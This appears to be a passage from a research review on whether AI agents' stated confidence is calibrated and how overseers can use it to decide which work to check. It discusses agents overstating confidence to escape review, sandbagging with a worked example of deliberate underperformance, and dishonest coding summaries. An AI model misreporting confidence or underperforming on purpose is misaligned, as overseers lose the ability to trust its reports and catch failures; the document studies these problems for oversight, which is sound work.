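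Confidence fell during these tasks, whereas the Sonnet models in the other study grew more confident. The studies used different tasks, models and forecasters, and Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself for the forecast. The two studies do not show which of these differences explains the opposite trends.

Seeing the finished patch did not reliably improve the forecasts.

| Forecast | GPT ECE | GPT AUROC | Gemini ECE | Gemini AUROC | Claude ECE | Claude AUROC |
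|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Finished patch | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Calibration clearly worsened only for GPT. It barely changed for Claude and improved for Gemini, whose forecasts before the work were almost all near 100%. AUROC fell for all three models, but 100 tasks are too few to establish differences of this size. Claude's AUROC of 0.64, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.78.

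Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on an exact internal name that the agent might not know. After seeing a tidy patch, the forecaster gave 82%, but the patch failed.

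Telling reviewers to look for bugs produced the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for every model. In one case, an ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in a patch that added one field to a list but ultimately failed. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still drop the field, and was 25% confident. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so it reduced overconfidence somewhat but didn't help distinguish good patches from bad ones. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered confidence more on bad patches, but the difference could be due to chance.

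None of these forecasts did as well as always stating the model's actual success rate, which would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores among the methods in the table were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

### Acting on an overconfident estimate

Barkan and colleagues also let models choose which tasks to attempt. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for a short programming task. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. They selected the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models had to state their chance of success and decide whether to accept without reasoning first, but they could see how their earlier contracts had turned out.

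After this experience, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose.

Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it earned more without getting better at distinguishing tasks it could solve from those it could not. When it accepted every task, it was not using the ability it already had to make this distinction. For example, a model that accepts 70% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of those it cannot will earn 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract.

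To test whether decisions matched the stated forecasts, the researchers grouped the offers by the profit the model had made so far and looked for a confidence threshold in each group. Accepting above the threshold and declining below it accounted for nearly all the decisions. They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If p is the threshold at profit w, the model should be indifferent there between accepting and declining:

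p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is the value of a given profit. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 when profit is zero. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar matters four times as much as winning one. The models all came out as averse to risk, and they valued more money above less, as a rational agent should. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the forecasts, and that the forecasts were the problem.

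Two problems weaken this conclusion. The models wrote the forecast just before the decision, in the same line, so the written number may have influenced the decision, rather than both coming from the same belief. A model could also have a high threshold without being risk-averse. If it succeeds only half the time when it states 80%, then 80% is the right threshold for maximizing average profit.

### When confidence becomes informative

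In a study of web research agents, final confidence reports were much more informative than earlier ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (*Last Step Matters*, 2026) tested five open models on two sets of questions whose answers are hard to find online and one set of expert-level exam questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Averaged over models and question sets, AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90%, but 0.85 at the last step. Combining stated confidence with signals from the model's word probabilities did not improve the early forecasts.

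The researchers attribute this pattern to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, one of the web sets, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of attempts, and 8.5 times on average. Confidence reported halfway through often concerns a lead that the agent will later drop. After the last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and success rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the attempt when the answer was correct, and 6 points lower when it was wrong.

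If this explanation is right, early confidence should be more useful when an agent cannot change course as easily. Li and colleagues tested three models on command-line tasks, where each action can alter files and so constrain later actions. The agents changed direction less often, and AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the tasks differ in other ways too.

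The agents' final confidence also separated success from failure far better than the reviews of finished patches did, possibly because a web agent can check a candidate answer against each clue in the question, whereas the patch reviewers could not run tests. Even so, the web agents were badly overconfident. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but they succeeded 31% of the time.

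Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using these reports. One made the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during an attempt. The other let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models on all three question sets.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent's confidence reports can have a high AUROC because the agent recognises hard tasks, even if it can't tell whether its current attempt is going wrong. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one, and succeeds nine times on the easy task and once on the hard one. It reports 0.9 confidence for every easy attempt and 0.1 for every hard one. These reports are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.90. But the failed attempt at the easy task got the same 0.9 as the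 nine successes, so the reports gave an overseer no reason to stop that attempt in particular.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara measures the two abilities separately. Between-task AUROC scores every attempt at a task by the agent's average confidence on that task, so it reflects only differences between tasks. Within-task AUROC, which is 0.5 in the example above, compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. An overseer needs the agent to have the first ability when deciding which tasks to give it, and the second when deciding whether to interrupt an attempt.

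Hathidara tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where the model succeeded in 20% of its attempts. At each step, the model chose an action and stated the probability that the attempt would eventually succeed. Over the first three steps, these probabilities had a between-task AUROC of 0.825 and a within-task AUROC of 0.606. The within-task figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.515 to 0.696, because only 20 of the 128 tasks had both successes and failures.

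Step count alone can predict success better than the agent's stated confidence. Over all steps, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.740, while a rule that scored each step lower than the one before had 0.817. The rule works because failed attempts tend to be longer. If every success took 10 steps and every failure took 50, four fifths of the steps in failed attempts would come later than any step in a successful one. Given one random step from each kind of attempt, the rule would rank the two correctly with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

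However, the step count can't predict failure early, because attempts that will succeed and attempts that will fail have the same count at any given step. Over the first three steps in ALFWorld, the rule had an AUROC of 0.499, while stated confidence had 0.689. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task and step, which removed any help from counting, confidence still had an AUROC of 0.633. The agent's stated confidence therefore contained some information about how its attempt was going, but not much.

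Confidence training of the kind described in the last section, when it targeted the eventual outcome of the attempt, mainly helped the agent recognize hard tasks. Over the first three steps, the overall AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the exact reward, but the within-task AUROC did not detectably improve. The trained agent ranked tasks better even at the first step, before the game had responded to any action.

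Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of this drop came from learning how rare success is. Failed attempts are so long that only 5.7% of steps belong to successful ones. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. In a second text game, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.476 to 0.506 after training, but an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.517.

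### When the overseer should check

Suppose letting a failure through is 10 times as bad as having to check a piece of work, and that a check always finds the failure in time. If the chance of success is p, skipping the check is on average 10(1 − p) times as bad as doing it. This is more than 1 when p is below 0.9, so the overseer should check any work with less than a 90% chance of success.

An agent now reports 95% confidence, but when it does so, its work succeeds only 70% of the time. The overseer skips the check, expecting an average loss of 0.5 per task, but the average loss is 3. Over 100 such tasks, the 30 failures produce a total loss of 300, compared with 100 if the overseer had checked every task, so the false report increases the overseer's loss by an average of 2 per task.

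Underconfidence is less harmful. If the agent reports 70% when the true rate is 95%, the overseer loses 1 by checking instead of an expected 0.5 by not checking. An unnecessary check wastes at most 1, but skipping a needed one can lose 9 more than checking would have. The threshold for checking also depends on how good the checks are. A check that finds only half of the failures saves 5(1 − p) on average, so it is worthwhile only when p is below 0.8.

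In a study by Li and colleagues, an average of 62% of attempts failed. Flagging every attempt with a final confidence below 0.9 caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts had failed. An overseer who checked only the flagged attempts would therefore check about 54 of every 100 and find 47 failures. About 15 of the other 46 would also be failures, so the agents were right only about 68% of the time when they reported at least 90% confidence. If a missed failure costs ten times as much as a check, the checks and missed failures together would cost as much as about 200 checks, twice as much as checking everything. Relying on the reports would save money only if a missed failure cost less than about three times as much as a check. These figures are approximate because they combine averages over different models and question sets.

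An overseer with a record of past reports can correct for overconfidence, for example by treating a reported 95% as 70%. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction reduced the ECE of GPT's forecasts on finished patches from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction doesn't change how the patches rank. With an AUROC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35%, few if any patches would have a corrected forecast above 90%, so the overseer would still have to check nearly all of them.

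The record also has to include work that the agent was confident about. An overseer who checks only low-confidence reports will not learn how often the high-confidence ones are wrong. Suppose the overseer checks a random 50 out of 1,000 reports that gave 95% confidence. If the true success rate is 70%, about 15 of the 50 will be failures, compared with two or three if the reports are accurate. The 50 should come from different tasks, because reports about the same attempt share one outcome.

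### What a usable report states

Some agents report only success or failure. In *From Language to Action* (2026), Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues describe a simulated household robot that ends each task by filing a status, a description of the task and a summary of its actions. The language models controlling it sometimes reported success when the task had failed. The robot searches its old reports when it plans new tasks, so a false report of success could mislead it later.

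Adding a percentage helps only if the overseer knows what it refers to. A usable report has four parts.

| Part | Example | Why the overseer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The patch will pass the project's hidden tests | "Success" might mean only that the program runs |
| Time | After 40 tool calls, before running the full tests | Later forecasts can use more evidence |
| Remaining budget | 30 tool calls and one submission | More attempts raise the chance of success |
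| Scoring | Squared error against the test results, on a random sample of tasks | The agent's best report depends on how the overseer will use and score it |

An agent's remaining budget can greatly change its honest forecast. Suppose each independent attempt at a fix has a 30% chance of working and the agent can test the result. It should report 30% with one attempt left and about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) with five.

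The event an agent forecasts can also change during a task. Barkan and colleagues' agents had to forecast whether they would fix the fault with their remaining tool calls. After submission, they had to judge whether their edits were correct. An agent that expects to find its mistakes later could reasonably give a high forecast while it works and a lower one for the same code if it had to submit immediately. In web research, a probability attached to one search step could refer to the current lead or to the final answer, and an agent that often changes direction should assign different probabilities to the two.

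Scoring an agent's forecasts requires a rule for tasks that the overseer stops. If the overseer cancels tasks with low forecasts, nobody observes whether they would have succeeded, and the remaining record doesn't represent all the agent's forecasts. Letting a small random sample of the low-confidence tasks finish would fill this gap, if failure is harmless.

### When overstating pays

Squared error rewards honesty only if nothing else depends on the report. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success. The expected penalty for reporting r is

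(r − 0.6)² + 0.24,

which is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.28 for a report of 0.8. If the overseer reviews only work reported below 0.8, the agent gains by reporting 0.8 whenever avoiding review is worth more than 0.04 to it. Such a preference could come from training that rewards an agent for completing tasks quickly, if review causes delays.

More generally, let t be the threshold for review and v the value of avoiding it. An agent whose true chance p is below t gains by reporting t if (t − p)² < v, that is, if p > t − √v. With v = 0.04, every agent less than 0.2 below the threshold gains by reporting t. Raising the threshold to 0.9 only changes which agents overstate their chances, because those with chances between 0.7 and 0.9 will now all report 0.9. If their true chances are spread evenly over that range, their work succeeds 80% of the time on average. At the costs in the earlier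 example, the overseer then loses an average of 2 per task by skipping checks that cost 1.

The overseer can reduce the distortion by giving the score more weight. Multiplying the squared error by four means the agent gains from overstating only when its chance of success is within 0.1 below the threshold, rather than 0.2. The overseer can also add a penalty equal to its own losses, which are 1 for a check and 10 for an undetected failure. For an agent with a 60% chance of success, the expected added penalty would be 4 if it escaped review and 1 if it accepted it. This second remedy works only if undetected failures are eventually discovered and the penalty outweighs whatever the agent gains from avoiding review.

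Incentives can also push reports down. An agent that receives a larger budget after a low forecast has an incentive to understate its chances of success. Barkan and colleagues discuss a related risk called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. To do this without being obvious, the model needs an accurate estimate of its own ability. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions but predicts that it can answer 90, including those 60. It aims to score 50, so it fails 40 of the 90 on purpose, chosen at random. It will get about two thirds of the other 50 right and score 33, which is well below its target and may reveal the sandbagging. Better self-knowledge would remove this error, so training for calibration could also help a model mislead its overseer.

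### Telling misreporting from honest error

An agent that gives an overconfident report may be honestly reporting its best estimate, which is wrong. It may also be misreporting, meaning that its report differs from what its own information supports or from the estimate that guides its actions. An overseer who sees only reports and outcomes cannot tell these cases apart, because in both, claims reported with 95% confidence might be correct 70% of the time.

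Logs can reveal some misreporting. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares what coding assistants tell their users with their tool outputs and reasoning traces. It counts a report as misleading if it would give the user a false picture when the assistant had accurate information available. For example, an assistant might say a feature works when its trace shows that it could not run the tests, or leave an error message out of its summary. The standard does not require an intention to deceive. It would not count a report from an agent that read all the evidence, mentioned every problem and was still too optimistic.

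Some developers publish figures on this kind of honesty. In June 2026, Anthropic released a system card, a document on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a guide to the card by the firm Digital Applied (2026), the new model wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in one test, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A low rate is good evidence against one form of misreporting, but it does not establish that an agent's stated confidence is calibrated, because an agent could disclose every failed test and still report 95% confidence in work that succeeds 70% of the time.

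According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reasoning traces are becoming a weaker check on what an agent knows, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

An experiment could vary what the agent gains from reporting high confidence while keeping the task, the evidence and the remaining budget the same.

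| Agent | Report with nothing at stake | Report when 0.9 avoids review | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and calibrated | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Honest but overconfident | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Misreporting to avoid review | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If an agent's confidence reports cluster just above the threshold for review, and the cluster shifts when the overseer changes the threshold, the agent is probably responding to the incentive to avoid review. None of the experiments on agents described above rewarded an agent for avoiding review, so they do not show how often this happens. In the software tasks, Barkan and colleagues told the agents that they would be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, not on whether they succeeded. The agents were still overconfident, which suggests that much of the error was unintentional.

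The comparison could miss habitual overstatement. If training had long rewarded confident reports, a model might overstate its chances even when it had nothing to gain, and it would look honest but overconfident in the table. Its choices might then reveal more than its reports. If an agent reports a 95% chance of success but turns down a bet that is profitable on average at any chance above 80%, it either doesn't believe its report or strongly dislikes risk. Offering it the same bet on a lottery with a known 95% chance of winning would help distinguish these explanations. The agent should make the forecast and the choice in separate conversations so that it can't match one to the other.
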